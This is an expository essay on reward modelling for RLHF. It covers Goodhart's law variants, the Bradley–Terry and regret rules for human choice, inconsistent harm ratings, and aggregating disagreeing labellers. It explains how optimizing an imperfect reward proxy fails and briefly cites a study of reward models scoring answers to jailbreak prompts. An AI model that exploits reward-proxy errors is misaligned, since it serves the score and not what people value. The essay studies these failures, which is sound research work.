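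Goodwin and Winsberg (2016), in *Missing the Forest for the Fish*, answered that the case depends on an analogy between the pond and real models, and that the analogy breaks down at important points. Nabergall, Navas and Winsberg (2017), in *An Antidote for Hawkmoths*, criticized the mathematics. A system is not structurally stable if even one nearby equation produces a different pattern, and the difference may be tiny. The solar system isn't structurally stable, but astronomers predict it very well. They also denied that the student's error was small. Almost any change to an equation, even one that describes quite different physics, will look small after one step if you scale it down enough. In another paper, Frigg and co-authors had printed a slightly different version of the true equation and reported the same maximum error of 0.005, when it was 0.04.

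Nabergall and colleagues accept that structural errors sometimes matter greatly. Seven to ten days before Hurricane Sandy hit the north-eastern United States in 2012, a European weather model correctly predicted that it would come ashore there, while an American model predicted that it would head out to sea. But they report that most small changes to climate models make little difference, and conclude that modellers have to judge case by case. Frigg and Smith (2022), in *An ineffective antidote for hawkmoths*, reject these criticisms and maintain that structural error limits what an unstable model can predict. Lam (2021), in *Climate modelling and structural stability*, finds that the two sides agree more than their tone suggests, since both think structural error can be a real problem and differ mainly over how often it is.

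Nabergall and colleagues have the stronger argument about burden of proof, because a theorem saying that some systems misbehave doesn't tell us how many do. But their point about one-step error weakens the case for certifying a model with a single accuracy figure, such as a reward model's rate of agreement with labellers. That rate describes average performance on one set of outputs, while training uses the scores repeatedly and changes the outputs each time. Developers have to measure whether the errors grow as they do in the pond, and experiments with larger "gold" reward models have since tried to do so.

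Thompson and Smith (2019), in *Escape from model-land*, give practical advice to people in this position. Model-land is the imaginary world in which a model's assumptions are true. They warn against basing decisions on quantities that are optimal only there, and they describe two ways out. For tasks like weather forecasting, where the answer soon arrives, modellers can keep comparing predictions with what happens. For tasks like projecting the climate in 2100 they can't, so they need expert judgment about how wrong the model may be. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change used such judgment in 2013. About 90% of its model runs for late-century temperature fell within a certain range, but the panel put the chance that the real temperature would fall within that range at only 66% or more.

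### Four variants of Goodhart's law

*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes several of these failures and applies the distinctions to machine learning and AI alignment. It describes a regulator who cares about a goal G but can observe only a proxy M, and who picks states of the world where M is high. The last column of the table, which links each variant to a model's range of validity, is an inference from the paper's descriptions.

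| Variant | Simple model | How the proxy fails |
|---|---|---|
| Regressional | M = G + random noise | Selection favours lucky errors, even inside the range |
| Extremal: model insufficiency | M = G + an error that is small in the observed region | Selection moves to where the error is large |
| Extremal: change of regime | G = M + x up to a boundary, and M + y beyond it | Selection crosses the boundary |
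| Causal | The regulator sets M directly, or sets something that links M and G | The action breaks the link |
| Adversarial | Another agent's goal becomes its old goal + M | Other people change the conditions |

Regressional failure is unavoidable with any imperfect proxy, but it is the mildest kind of failure because a higher proxy score still means a better expected result. If the goal and the noise vary equally and both follow a bell curve, a state that scores 4 points above average on the proxy can be expected to be only 2 points above average on the goal. Regressional failure would also account for the luck in a monetary target's past record.

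Causal failure can happen even when a regulator understands the existing relationships perfectly, which is similar to Lucas's point about true coefficients. Manheim and Garrabrant give the example of using a model of wind speed to decide where to build windmills, when enough windmills in one place will slow the wind.

In the adversarial variant, other people cause the failure. The standard example is a story, possibly untrue, that the British authorities in India offered a reward for dead cobras and people began breeding them to collect the reward. Banks that invent new kinds of deposit also fit this pattern. Lucas's sellers fit it more loosely, since Manheim and Garrabrant require only that the other agents have different goals, not that they mean harm. Manheim and Garrabrant caution that their categories don't exactly match what Goodhart or Lucas originally said.

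The extremal variant is the closest to the engineer's problem with the gas cylinder. Manheim and Garrabrant divide it into two cases, which require different evidence to justify using a proxy beyond the range where it was tested. One case is model insufficiency. Suppose the true value of some quantity s is s − 0.01s³, and the proxy is s. As long as s stays between 0 and 1, the proxy is never off by more than 0.01, and anyone testing it there would reasonably leave out the cubic term. But the true value peaks when s is about 5.8 and falls back to zero when s is 10. Because the same formula holds throughout, very precise measurements below 1 could in principle have revealed the problem. The ideal gas law fails in this way as carbon dioxide gets denser, and the engineer could see the error growing with a pressure gauge.

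Suppose the true value G equals the proxy score M until M reaches 10, and M − 5 after that. A score of 9.9 means a true value of 9.9, but a score of 10.1 means a true value of 5.1. No measurement below 10, however precise, reveals the drop. Manheim and Garrabrant's example is an instrument that reads too low once the wind exceeds the speed it was designed for. Carbon dioxide also has a boundary, at the point where it begins to turn into liquid. Knowing about a boundary in advance requires either a theory that predicts it or a test beyond it.

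A reward model for summaries could fail in both ways. If longer summaries are usually a little better because they cover more, a score that rises steadily with length will be nearly right for short summaries and increasingly wrong for long ones. Developers could catch this by asking people to judge gradually longer summaries and checking whether the score drifts away from their judgments. But past some length, people may stop checking each claim against the original and judge a summary by how thorough it seems. Collecting more of their judgments won't show developers that the standard has changed.

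## Bradley–Terry and regret: two rules for how people choose

The Bradley–Terry rule has its roots in psychology and chess. In 1927 the psychologist Louis Thurstone proposed that when people compare two things, such as two weights, each makes an impression whose strength varies a little from one occasion to the next, and people pick the one that makes the stronger impression. He assumed that the variation follows a bell curve. At about the same time the mathematician Ernst Zermelo devised a similar formula for rating chess players. According to Hamilton, Tawn and Firth's *The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley-Terry model* (2023), Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry rediscovered Zermelo's formula in 1952. In 1959 Duncan Luce derived it from an axiom about how people choose among any number of options. In 2017 Christiano and colleagues brought the Bradley–Terry rule to modern reward learning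 as a special case of Luce's rule.

For two outputs with rewards r₁ and r₂, the probability that a person chooses the first is

P(first) = e^(r₁) / (e^(r₁) + e^(r₂)) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r₁ − r₂)))

If the rewards are 2 and 1, this is 7.39 / (7.39 + 2.72), or 73%.

Training infers rewards from people's choices by minimizing an average loss. The loss for each comparison is −ln P, where P is the probability the formula gives to the person's choice. With rewards of 2 and 1, the loss is 0.31 if the person chose the first output and 1.31 if they chose the second. A model that gave every choice a probability of 50% would have a loss of 0.69. If 73 people in 100 choose the first output, a reward gap of 1 gives the lowest average loss. If 90 do, the best gap is ln(90/10), or about 2.2.

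Developers rarely have a hundred choices about the same pair. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (Sun, Shen and Ton, 2024) contrasts reward modelling with public chatbot rankings, one of which rated 130 models from more than 1.7 million comparisons. In reward modelling, each output typically appears in only one comparison, so the network has to pool evidence from similar outputs. Sun and colleagues prove that with enough comparisons the scores approach the true rewards, up to a constant, but their proof assumes that people choose by the Bradley–Terry rule.

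### What the formula assumes

Sun and colleagues also set out the assumptions the rule requires. Every output has a fixed true reward. Each labeller perceives that reward plus a personal bias, and chooses the output with the higher total. The difference between a labeller's biases on the two outputs follows the same bell-shaped logistic distribution for every pair.

So the rule puts all outputs on one scale, however different their merits, and doesn't allow preferences to run in a circle. It makes the chance of a "wrong" choice depend only on the reward gap, so a wrong choice is as likely between two nearly identical outputs as between two very different ones with the same gap. It also rules out any influence from other options. *A continuous rating method for preferential voting* (2008) describes this as Luce's axiom, under which the ratio between the probabilities of two choices doesn't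 depend on what else is available.

Under the formula, odds multiply. If people choose A over B by about 2.7 to 1 and B over C by the same odds, they must choose A over C by about 7.4 to 1, or 88% of the time. Hamilton and colleagues report that the statistician I. J. Good derived the whole formula from this property in 1955. With enough repeated comparisons, anyone can test the rule by checking whether the odds multiply, without knowing any of the rewards.

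Hamilton and colleagues collect about two dozen derivations, including one based on the playground game of conkers. This shows how natural the formula is, but many of the derivations start from what someone might want in a rating system, such as simplicity, so they are not evidence that people choose this way.

### Cycles and near-copies

*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) constructs an example in which the odds don't multiply. A prompt has four possible answers, a, b, c and d. People choose b over d 98% of the time and d over c 94.4% of the time. From those two figures, Bradley–Terry predicts that they will choose b over c 99.9% of the time, but they do so only 35.6% of the time. People therefore usually choose b over d, d over c, and c over b, and no set of four rewards can reproduce that cycle.

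Training produces scores anyway. In the example, the starting policy writes b half the time, c 30% of the time, and a and d 10% each. If labellers compare answers drawn in those proportions, the best-fitting scores put c at the top and d near the bottom, although 94.4% of people choose d over c. Answer c ranks first because it usually beats b, the answer it is most often compared with. If labellers saw every pair equally often, b and d would almost tie for first place, with c well behind.

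If people follow Bradley–Terry, the mix of comparisons affects only how precise the scores are, but if their choices are circular, the mix can change the ranking. A developer could then retrain on a new policy's outputs and get a different ranking even though people's preferences hadn't changed. The four answers were invented for a proof, so they don't show how common circular choices are.

The standard objection to Luce's axiom imagines a commuter who drives half of the time and takes a red bus the other half. The bus company then adds a blue bus that is identical except for its color. The axiom keeps the odds between the car and the red bus at 1 to 1, and the two buses are equally attractive, so it predicts that the commuter will now drive only a third of the time. A real commuter would presumably still drive half of the time and split the other half between the buses. Luce saw this difficulty,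 and Hamilton and colleagues note that he expected complex choices made in stages, such as first choosing between car and bus, to depend on how people group the options.

Most reward models learn from pairs, with no third option to interfere, but near-copies can still make Bradley–Terry predict wrongly. Suppose two summaries divide labellers evenly, so Bradley–Terry gives them equal scores. An editor fixes a typo in the first, and 95% of labellers choose the corrected version over the original. Bradley–Terry then predicts that 95% will also choose the corrected version over the other summary. It's far more likely that about half will still prefer the other summary, because whatever divided them matters more than a typo.

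### The right order and the wrong distances

A reward model trained with a false rule for how people choose can still rank outputs correctly. Sun and colleagues assume only that people usually choose the better output, and do so more reliably when the gap in true reward is larger. Thurstone's rule and Bradley–Terry both satisfy this assumption, as do many other rules.

Fitting Bradley–Terry amounts to choosing scores so that each output's predicted number of wins equals its actual number. If all outputs are compared against the same mix of other outputs, better ones win more often and get higher scores, whatever the shape of the noise. Sun and colleagues propose replacing the formula with an ordinary classifier that predicts whether an output won its comparison without seeing the other output. They report from over 12,000 training runs that this works as an alternative.

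They argue that a reward model only needs to put outputs in the right order, because stretching or squeezing the scores doesn't change which output is best. This is true when a developer generates several answers and keeps the one with the highest score, but not when a policy is trained with a KL penalty, because the result then depends on the distances between scores. Suppose the starting policy is equally likely to write either of two answers and the penalty constant β is 1. The ideal trained policy writes the better answer 73% of the time if the gap between their scores is 1, and 95% of the time if the gap is 3.

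The distances between scores also matter when results are uncertain. A style of answer that scores 3 half the time and 0 otherwise averages 1.5, which is higher than a style that always scores 1. If we replace every score with its square root, the order of the individual answers stays the same, but the risky style now averages 0.87, which is lower than the other style's 1.

The inferred distances depend on the assumed noise. Hamilton and colleagues say that fitted Thurstone and Bradley–Terry models are usually very similar, and *Parameter Estimation for Thurstone Choice Models* (2017) cites a 1992 study by Hal Stern suggesting that the choice between such rules matters little in practice. This holds for moderate gaps. The table shows the probability of choosing the better output under each rule, with Thurstone's scale adjusted so that the two rules agree at a gap of 1.

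| Reward gap | Bradley–Terry | Thurstone |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73.1% | 73.1% |
| 2 | 88.1% | 89.1% |
| 4 | 98.2% | 99.3% |
| 6 | 99.75% | 99.99% |

At a gap of 2, the choice probabilities under the two rules differ by one percentage point, and telling the rules apart would take thousands of comparisons. At a gap of 6, people who follow Bradley–Terry choose the worse output more than 20 times as often as people who follow Thurstone's rule. So if labellers choose one output 99.75% of the time, the inferred gap is 6 under Bradley–Terry and 4.6 under Thurstone's rule.

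Careless mistakes distort large gaps even more. If labellers answer at random 10% of the time, as Christiano and colleagues assumed, they choose the worse output at least 5% of the time. Without a correction for this, the gap the formula gives from plentiful data will never exceed about 2.9, however much better one output is. Sun and colleagues also find that the bound their proof gives on the error in a gap grows as people's choices become more one-sided, and they recommend comparing outputs that are fairly close in reward.

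### Judging behaviour over time

When people compare clips of a robot or a game, designers also have to decide what people respond to in a clip. They usually assume that people respond to the sum of the rewards during the clip, known as its partial return. W. Bradley Knox and co-authors reject this assumption in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*. In one of their examples, the first clip shows a car speeding towards a brick wall but ends before the car hits it. The second shows a car escaping a likely crash with only a scrape. The first clip has the higher partial return because the crash happens after it ends, but most people would surely prefer the second.

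Knox and colleagues propose that people judge a clip by its regret, which measures how far the behaviour falls short of the best available. When chance plays no part,

regret = V(start) − [reward during the clip + V(end)]

where V is the most reward that the agent could still collect from a given situation. Regret is zero if every move was the best one possible. The rule then puts regret into the same formula as before, so P(first) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(regret₂ − regret₁))).

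Suppose an agent loses one point for every step until it reaches a goal five steps away. In the first clip it takes two steps towards the goal, and in the second it takes two steps away. The rewards in each clip sum to −2, so the summed-reward rule predicts no preference. The regret of the first clip is −5 − (−2 − 3) = 0, and that of the second is −5 − (−2 − 7) = 4, so the regret rule predicts that 98% of people will choose the first.

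When chance is involved, the regret rule compares each action's expected result with that of the best alternative. Under this rule, buying a lottery ticket is a mistake even if the ticket wins, whereas the summed-reward rule favours buying a ticket that wins.

### What choices can reveal

The two rules also differ in how much a developer could learn from people who followed them. Knox and colleagues call a rule identifiable if unlimited choices between every possible pair of clips would always be enough to recover a reward function with the same best policies as the true one. They prove that the regret rule is identifiable and that the summed-reward rule can fail in at least three ways.

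The first failure involves risk. Suppose an agent can take a safe action worth 0 points or a gamble that wins a prize half the time and loses 10 points otherwise. The agent should gamble if the prize is 11, because the gamble is then worth 0.5 on average, but not if the prize is 9, because it is then worth −0.5. People who compare total reward without error rank winning above playing safe and playing safe above losing, so they make the same choices in both cases. People who compare regret would prefer the gamble, whether it wins or loses, if the prize is 11, and the safe action if it is 9.

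If people make Bradley–Terry mistakes, their choices reveal the size of the prize only through how often they make those mistakes. They would choose the safe outcome over the win about once in 60,000 comparisons if the prize is 11, and once in 8,000 if it is 9. Telling these two prizes apart requires an enormous dataset and confidence that the formula describes such rare mistakes correctly.

The summed-reward rule also fails when an agent can end a task early or late. Adding a constant to the reward for every step doesn't change the rule's predictions for clips of equal length, but it can reverse the agent's goal. For example, changing the reward from −1 to +1 per step can make an agent avoid reaching its destination instead of hurrying there.

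The third failure occurs with single-step clips, which contain no information about how much the person values later rewards compared with earlier ones. Knox and colleagues point out that language-model training typically treats a whole answer as one step.

All of this concerns what ideal choices would reveal. To test whether real people choose by regret, Knox and colleagues used a simple delivery game. A van moves around a 10 × 10 grid, earning 50 points for reaching its destination and losing 50 for hitting a sheep. Coins, roadblocks and the road surface add or subtract smaller amounts. The participants learned these values as sums of money, drove the van themselves, and then compared 40 to 50 pairs of clips each. After removing people who had misunderstood the game, the team had 1,812 choices from 50 people.

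On choices held back from fitting, the summed-reward rule had a loss of 0.62, the same as a rule that gave every actual choice a probability of 54%. The regret rule had a loss of 0.57, which is equivalent to a probability of 57%. The regret rule described people's choices better, but neither rule did much better than a coin toss. Some pairs may have been too close for any rule to predict.

The advantage carried over to learned rewards, mainly when data was scarce. With about 180 or more choices, both rules always led to near-optimal driving, but with fewer, regret succeeded more often. The comparison favored the summed-reward rule, because the team had gathered a second batch of choices solely to help it. Without that batch, the rule had led to driving worse than random. But the setting also suited regret, because the participants knew the reward values and the game was simple enough to compute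 the best possible play. The regret rule requires that computation, and nobody can compute V for most real tasks.

### Beliefs about the agent

The regret rule assumes that people judge each action as though the agent will behave perfectly afterwards. Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues (2025) argue in *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* that people instead consider what they think the agent can do. Suppose a car can take a short road along a cliff or a longer one inland. The short road is better if the car drives perfectly, but if it drives clumsily, a labeller who approves the short road may teach it to drive off the cliff. Their rule replaces the best possible future in the regret formula with the future the labeller expects from this agent.

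They tested the idea with videos from a driving simulator. Some participants first watched the car drive well, others watched it drift across lanes and crash, and a control group watched neither. All then compared 15 pairs of clips, each with a faster drive and a more cautious one. After quality checks, each group had 46 people. The analysis used only answers that participants gave with extreme confidence. Those who had seen the crashes favoured caution more than those who had seen good driving (p = 0.015), but the effect was small, and the control group didn't differ significantly from either. The study is decent evidence that beliefs influence choices, though it can't establish that people use this particular formula.

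A simulation by Dandekar and colleagues suggests why the beliefs matter. They trained agents that sometimes moved at random, using artificial labellers that assumed different rates of random movement. At three of the four rates tested, the agent did best when the labeller's assumption was correct. When the agent moved at random half of the time, a labeller that assumed this rate led to an average return of −7.4, compared with −8.5 for one that assumed no random movement. The exception was an agent that moved at random 10% of the time, which did better with a labeller that assumed no random movement.

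### Training people to fit the rule

Researchers can also keep the rule and change how people choose. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025), in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, tried this using versions of the delivery game. They showed some participants each clip's summed reward or its regret, trained others to work out one of these quantities, and for others changed only the question. The neutral question was "Which path do you prefer?" They instead asked which path had better immediate outcomes to encourage people to use summed reward, and which path reflected better decision-making to encourage them to use regret.

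| Intervention | Intended rule | Did choices move towards it? | Was the learned reward better? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Showing the quantity | Summed reward | Yes | Yes |
| | Regret | Yes | Yes |
| Training | Summed reward | Yes | No, worse |
| | Regret | Yes | Yes |
| Training, then a different game | Summed reward | Yes | Yes |
| | Regret | No clear change | Yes |
| Changing the question | Summed reward | Yes, slightly | Yes |
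| | Regret | Not significantly | Yes |

The last column compares each group with a control group. The researchers based these comparisons on performance curves, without a statistical test. Only the first intervention had around 40 people per group. The others had nine or ten, so the smaller differences are weak evidence. In the different game, people trained on regret chose much as the control group did, yet the reward learned from their choices was better. This result is hard to explain if the training worked by making people follow the regret rule. The researchers suspect that calculating regret and then learning a new game tired people out.

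A further test added tunnels that moved the van to a random place. In this test, the wording meant to encourage the regret rule had no significant effect on people's choices. Another wording, meant to encourage a third rule that counts good and bad luck, significantly shifted their choices towards the regret rule instead.

The most informative result is in the third row, where training made people follow the summed-reward rule more closely, but the reward learned from their choices was worse than the control group's. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues attribute this to the rule's identifiability problems. A developer can therefore make people's choices match the assumed rule and still learn a worse reward, because choices that fit the rule perfectly may contain too little information about what people value.

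### Correcting the rule or changing the people

These projects use different methods to bring the rule and people's choices closer together, although relating them to the philosophers' categories is an inference. Replacing summed reward with regret is de-idealization of the kind McMullin described. Knox and colleagues note that the regret rule reduces to the summed-reward rule when both clips start from the same situation and run to the end of the task with no chance involved. Sommerfeld's model of the atom similarly reduces to Bohr's at low speeds.

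This suggests where the older rule is valid. Two complete chatbot answers to the same prompt come close to meeting those conditions, and Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues say that the differences between the rules effectively disappear in most language-model training. They expect the differences to matter more when language models learn from longer sequences of decisions. The rule that Dandekar and colleagues propose removes another false assumption, that the agent will act perfectly after the clip ends. Both corrections keep the Bradley–Terry formula, so neither can represent circular preferences.

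Training labellers is different because it changes their choices to fit the model. An engineer could similarly keep the pressure in a gas cylinder low instead of correcting the ideal gas law. This is sensible, and it resembles the shielding that Cartwright thinks most regularities need, but the law remains just as inaccurate for dense gas. The engineer has to keep the pressure low for as long as anyone relies on the law, and a developer would likewise have to ensure that labellers keep following their training when they are tired or the task changes.

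Training labellers changes how they choose, which is a problem if the reward model is meant to describe how people naturally choose. If the model is meant to capture what people value, and choices are only a way to measure that, training can improve the measurement without changing what is measured. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues say they want to do this by changing how people express their preferences but not the reward function behind them. In the delivery game, they could assume that this reward function stayed fixed because they had taught it to the participants. With real labellers, nobody knows the reward function, so a developer who asks about "immediate outcomes" can't easily check whether the question has improved the measurement or changed what people care about.

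Dandekar and colleagues recommend the milder intervention of showing labellers representative examples of what the agent currently does. This also changes people's choices, but it does so by giving them accurate information, and it would help even if nobody knew the right choice rule. They warn that a developer could use the same method to manipulate labellers by hiding the agent's failures. For example, a labeller who has seen only a car's best drives may approve the cliff road for a car that can't stay on it.

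## Harm ratings: whether there is a preference to model

Researchers told participants in the delivery game what a coin or a sheep was worth. People who rate how harmful a request to a chatbot is aren't given such values, and some of them may have no settled view for a reward model to learn. If a labeller has no preference, the model's score can't be right or wrong about it, whereas a gas has a pressure even if every model of it is wrong.

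It isn't obvious which human quantity a reward model should represent. A person might click on an alarming headline, judge the article misleading, prefer to have read something else, and value being well informed. A model trained on their clicks would recommend more such articles, but one trained on their judgments would not. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) note in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* that the word "preference" itself can mean a disposition to choose something, a liking for it, or a judgment that it is better all things considered.

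Researchers often overlook these differences. In *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*, Smart, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) reviewed 94 papers on aligning AI with human values and found that 79% did not define values and 82% used preferences as a proxy for them. The reviewers agreed only about 75% of the time on whether a paper defined values, so the 79% figure is rough.

### Four kinds of response

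*Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) draws on decades of survey research to argue that researchers should find out whether ratings express preferences before working out how to combine them. In 1964 Philip Converse found that people's answers to the same political questions, asked months apart, were only weakly related on several issues. Many people seemed to have no opinion but answered anyway. Psychologists later found that people may choose A over B and still give B the higher score, and that they choose differently when the same outcome is described as "90% survival" rather than "10% mortality".

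Ghafouri and colleagues sort responses into four kinds. A non-attitude is an answer with no preference behind it. A constructed preference is a judgment formed on the spot, based on whatever stands out at the time. A measurement artifact comes from a fault in the process, such as a rater misreading the task. A genuine preference is a real attitude, though it may not be fully formed.

To test whether someone has a firm preference, researchers can ask the same question again later, reword it without changing its meaning, reverse the order of the options, or compare the person's answers to several questions about the same value. Someone with a firm preference should answer consistently. But two labellers can both be consistent while answering different questions, for example if one takes "helpful" to mean informative and the other takes it to mean supportive.

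The team applied the repeat test to PRISM, a dataset in which people scored chatbot answers on a 100-point scale. They found 136 pairs of near-identical items that the same person had scored at least 15 points apart. In 44 of these pairs, the prompt, answer and chatbot were identical. In most of the others, the answers differed, so different scores may have been fair. The team classified the 44 identical pairs by hand.

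| Kind of response | Cases | Example | Scores from one person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude | 25 | A friendly reply to "Hello" | 10, 50, 100 |
| Constructed preference | 14 | A neutral reply about whether Kanye West is a good role model | 87, 54 |
| Measurement artifact | 4 | A reply that only repeats the question | 47, 1 |
| Genuine but unsettled preference | 1 | A reply agreeing that nobody who leads an insurrection can be a good person | 63, 85 |

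The researchers looked only at inconsistent scores, so, as they acknowledge, these counts don't show how common non-attitudes are among ratings in general. They also point out that all 18 cases involving greetings and similar small talk were non-attitudes. That is weaker evidence than it sounds, because they classed a case as a non-attitude largely when they couldn't think of any preference someone might have about it.

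### Rewording a dangerous request

In PluriHarms, a second dataset, 100 people rated how harmful prompts were on a scale from 0 to 100. Ghafouri and colleagues found three pairs of prompts that they considered equivalent in meaning.

| Subject of the two prompts | Average rating, first wording | Average rating, second wording | Raters whose two scores differed by more than 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Education of Goldman Sachs executives | 6.2 | 6.2 | 5% |
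| Reverse-engineering an app | 48.2 | 49.3 | 22% |
| Overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems | 79.6 | 64.7 | 24% |

One person rated one reactor prompt 100 and the other 0. For a reward model, the average ratings matter more than individual swings. More than a fifth of raters scored the two app prompts very differently, but those differences nearly cancelled out. The differences on the reactor prompts didn't cancel out, so a model trained on these ratings would learn to score one wording as 15 points more harmful than the other.

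The raters may have had a reason to rate the two reactor prompts differently. One asks how to increase reactivity rapidly while ignoring alarms, and the other asks how to maximize power output while suppressing automatic shutdown. Someone could reasonably find the first more sinister. A single researcher decided which prompts were equivalent, and Ghafouri and colleagues accept that others might disagree.

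### Removing the inconsistent raters

Ghafouri and colleagues report that removing the most inconsistent raters flips the majority's verdict on whether a prompt is harmful for 18.6% of prompts, and moves average ratings by about 13 points out of 100. But the 13 points is the gap between the more consistent half of the raters and the less consistent half, whose scores were 13.2 points lower. If the halves are equal in size, removing the less consistent one would raise the overall average by only about 6.6 points.

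The team simulated panels of five raters per prompt to count flipped verdicts. The majority verdict changed for 17 prompts when the panels came only from the more consistent half of raters instead of from everyone, and for 11 when they came only from the less consistent half. The team doesn't explain how it got from these counts to 18.6%.

"Inconsistent" also has a special meaning in this analysis, which didn't use repeated or reworded prompts. The team grouped the prompts into 36 themes, such as privacy, and calculated for each rater and theme

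inconsistency = variance of the ratings within the theme / variance expected in random sets of the same person's ratings

They read a ratio near 1 as a sign of weak or absent preferences. But a rater who gives every privacy prompt 90 and every finance prompt 10, whatever it asks, has a ratio of 0. A more careful rater might give 90 to requests for help with a crime and 10 to innocent questions, with equal numbers of each under both themes. That rater's ratio is about 1, even if they would give the same scores a month later. So the stricter ratings of the "consistent" half may partly come from people who judge by topic.

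Ghafouri and colleagues accept that labellers probably have stable preferences when one answer is clearly better, and that someone who chooses A over B in 75% of contexts has a weak preference that may be worth training on. They don't know whether filtering raters would improve a reward model.

Their evidence also consists of scores, whereas most reward models learn from comparisons, which Christiano and colleagues had found to be more consistent. Someone who gives a greeting 10 one day and 100 the next might still pick the same one of two greetings on both days. Widely used RLHF datasets can't show whether this happens, because the same person rarely judges the same item twice. The team estimates that collecting this data by repeating 5% of the items would add $250 to a $5,000 project.

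The damage non-attitudes do depends on whether they are random. Suppose 30% of labellers have no view and choose at random, while 90% of the rest prefer the better of two answers. The better answer then wins 78% of the time. Under Bradley–Terry, the usual rule linking scores to choices, the random choices shrink the gap between the two scores from 2.2 to 1.3, but the order is still right. Now suppose the 30% without a view always pick the longer answer, while 60% of the rest prefer a short, accurate one. The accurate answer wins only 42% of the time, so the model ranks it lower. Collecting more comparisons would make the estimate more precise without correcting the ranking.

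### Adding up people who disagree

A reward model can also go wrong when everyone has a firm preference but people disagree. *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025) gives an example in which five people rank three colours. Two rank them red, green, blue, and the other three rank them blue, red, green. Suppose each person compares every pair of colours once.

| Colour | Wins | Total wins | Bradley–Terry score |
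|---|---|---|---|
| Red | 2 against blue, 5 against green | 7 | 1.55 |
| Blue | 3 against red, 3 against green | 6 | 1.24 |
| Green | 0 against red, 2 against blue | 2 | 0 |

Bradley–Terry training matches each option's predicted wins to its actual wins, so when every pair comes up equally often, the option with the most wins gets the highest score. Here that option is red. The fitted model predicts that 58% of choices between red and blue will favour red, but only 40% do.

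Ranking options by their total wins is a voting rule called the Borda count. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) proved that Bradley–Terry training ranks outputs by Borda count whenever it has unlimited data on all pairs and a flexible enough model. The paper traces the problem to hidden context, meaning anything that affects a choice but isn't an input to the reward model. In the colour example, the hidden context is who is choosing. It could also be the instructions a labeller followed or the day of the week. Neither the individuals nor the majority in the example have circular preferences, so the problem comes purely from treating different people as one.

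Choosing red is defensible, since nobody ranks it last and two people rank blue last. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) describes the Borda count as favouring consensus candidates. But red wins only because green, which is nobody's favourite, is an option, and without green, blue would win by three to two. The rule also rewards dishonesty. If two of blue's supporters pretended to prefer green to red, red would drop to five wins and blue would come first with six.

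Counting wins also leaves out how much people care. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a college-admissions chatbot, most of whose users are well off and would rather not read about Pell Grants, a form of US aid for low-income students. Suppose that reading about the grants lowers the benefit to 80% of users by 1 point each and raises it for the other 20% by 50 points each. The information adds 9.2 points per user on average, but it loses four-fifths of its comparisons, so the reward model gives it a lower score. If that 20% gained only 1 point each, the average would be −0.6, but the comparisons would be the same.

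Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no method can always recover the average benefit from comparisons like these. They also show that the ranking matches the average benefit if hidden context independently adds the same kind of random variation to every output.

They then tested a real case of hidden context, a public dataset in which half the comparisons were about which answer was more helpful and half about which was less harmful. They gave reward models pairs of answers to jailbreak prompts, which people write to trick a chatbot into misbehaving. A model trained only on the helpfulness comparisons preferred the harmful answer for 52% of the prompts, compared with 4% for a model trained only on the harmlessness comparisons and 25% for one trained on both.

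To fix this, the researchers replaced the single score with a range of possible scores, which widens where labellers disagree. When they scored answers by the low end of the range, the best version ranked the harmful answer higher for only 13% of the prompts. Its accuracy in judging helpfulness was 66%, compared with 68% for the ordinary model trained on the same data. In the terms used for the ideal gas, this change is a de-idealization because it drops the false assumption that everyone shares one hidden score.

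*Distortion of AI Alignment* (2025) assumes that each person follows Bradley–Terry with their own values, and proves a limit on how much better the best option can be than the Borda winner. The limit depends on how reliably people choose. If they pick the best conceivable output over the worst 73% of the time, the formula implies that the best option is worth at most 1.17 times as much as the Borda winner, averaged over everyone. If they do so 99.3% of the time, the limit rises to about 6.4 times, and if they never err, there is no limit. Mistakes lower the limit because people make fewer of them about things they care about more, so their error rate reveals how strongly they feel.

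*The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026) cites a more pessimistic result, that circular majorities become almost certain as the pool of labellers grows. This can't be true of every population, because a thousand copies of the five colour voters would still prefer blue to red and red to green. Researchers still disagree about how much this matters in practice, and the bibliography of *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) includes a reply titled *RLHF Is a Decent Utilitarian Aligner*.

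### Whether the score represents anything

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest that people form preferences by evaluating options against several standards, weighing those standards against one another where they can, and then deciding. Sometimes the weighing fails. For example, someone who must choose between likely poverty in a democracy and material security without political freedom may find neither option better, yet not think them equal. A reward model has to give each option a number, so it can't distinguish this from a tie.

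Zhi-Xuan and colleagues conclude that utility functions are at best approximate representations of preferences. That alone is no reason to give them up, since the ideal gas law is approximate too. A more serious problem is that, without knowing the reasons for someone's choices, we can't reliably predict how they would judge something new. A labeller may have preferred short summaries because they were clearer, or because it was late in the day. Either reason explains those choices, but the two imply different judgments of a short, confusing summary.

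Charlie Steiner goes further in *Goodhart: Endgame*, the last post in the blog series *Reducing Goodhart*, arguing that people are physical systems and that any claim about what they want depends on how we choose to model them. Several models may fit the same person, with no "True Values" to settle which is right, so we can only compare one set of inferred values with another. The reasonable models mostly agree in familiar situations but disagree in strange ones, where Steiner thinks we find "the entire notion of human preferences breaking down".

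If some harm ratings reflect no underlying preference, there is no true reward in those cases for a proxy to differ from, and overoptimization needs a new definition. Optimizing a proxy is still dangerous, because if it goes wrong even when a true reward exists, it's unlikely to go better without one.

Steiner's case that there are no true values is less convincing than the case that they would be hard to find. Several models might fit someone's behaviour only because behaviour is limited evidence. Steiner suspects that even the exact state of a brain would leave room for different interpretations, but doesn't show this. The practical advice, to keep AI systems from pushing the world into states where models of us conflict, is sensible whether or not true values exist. The main difficulty with this advice, which a reader of the post pointed out, is that sometimes every option is unfamiliar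 because the future differs from the past.

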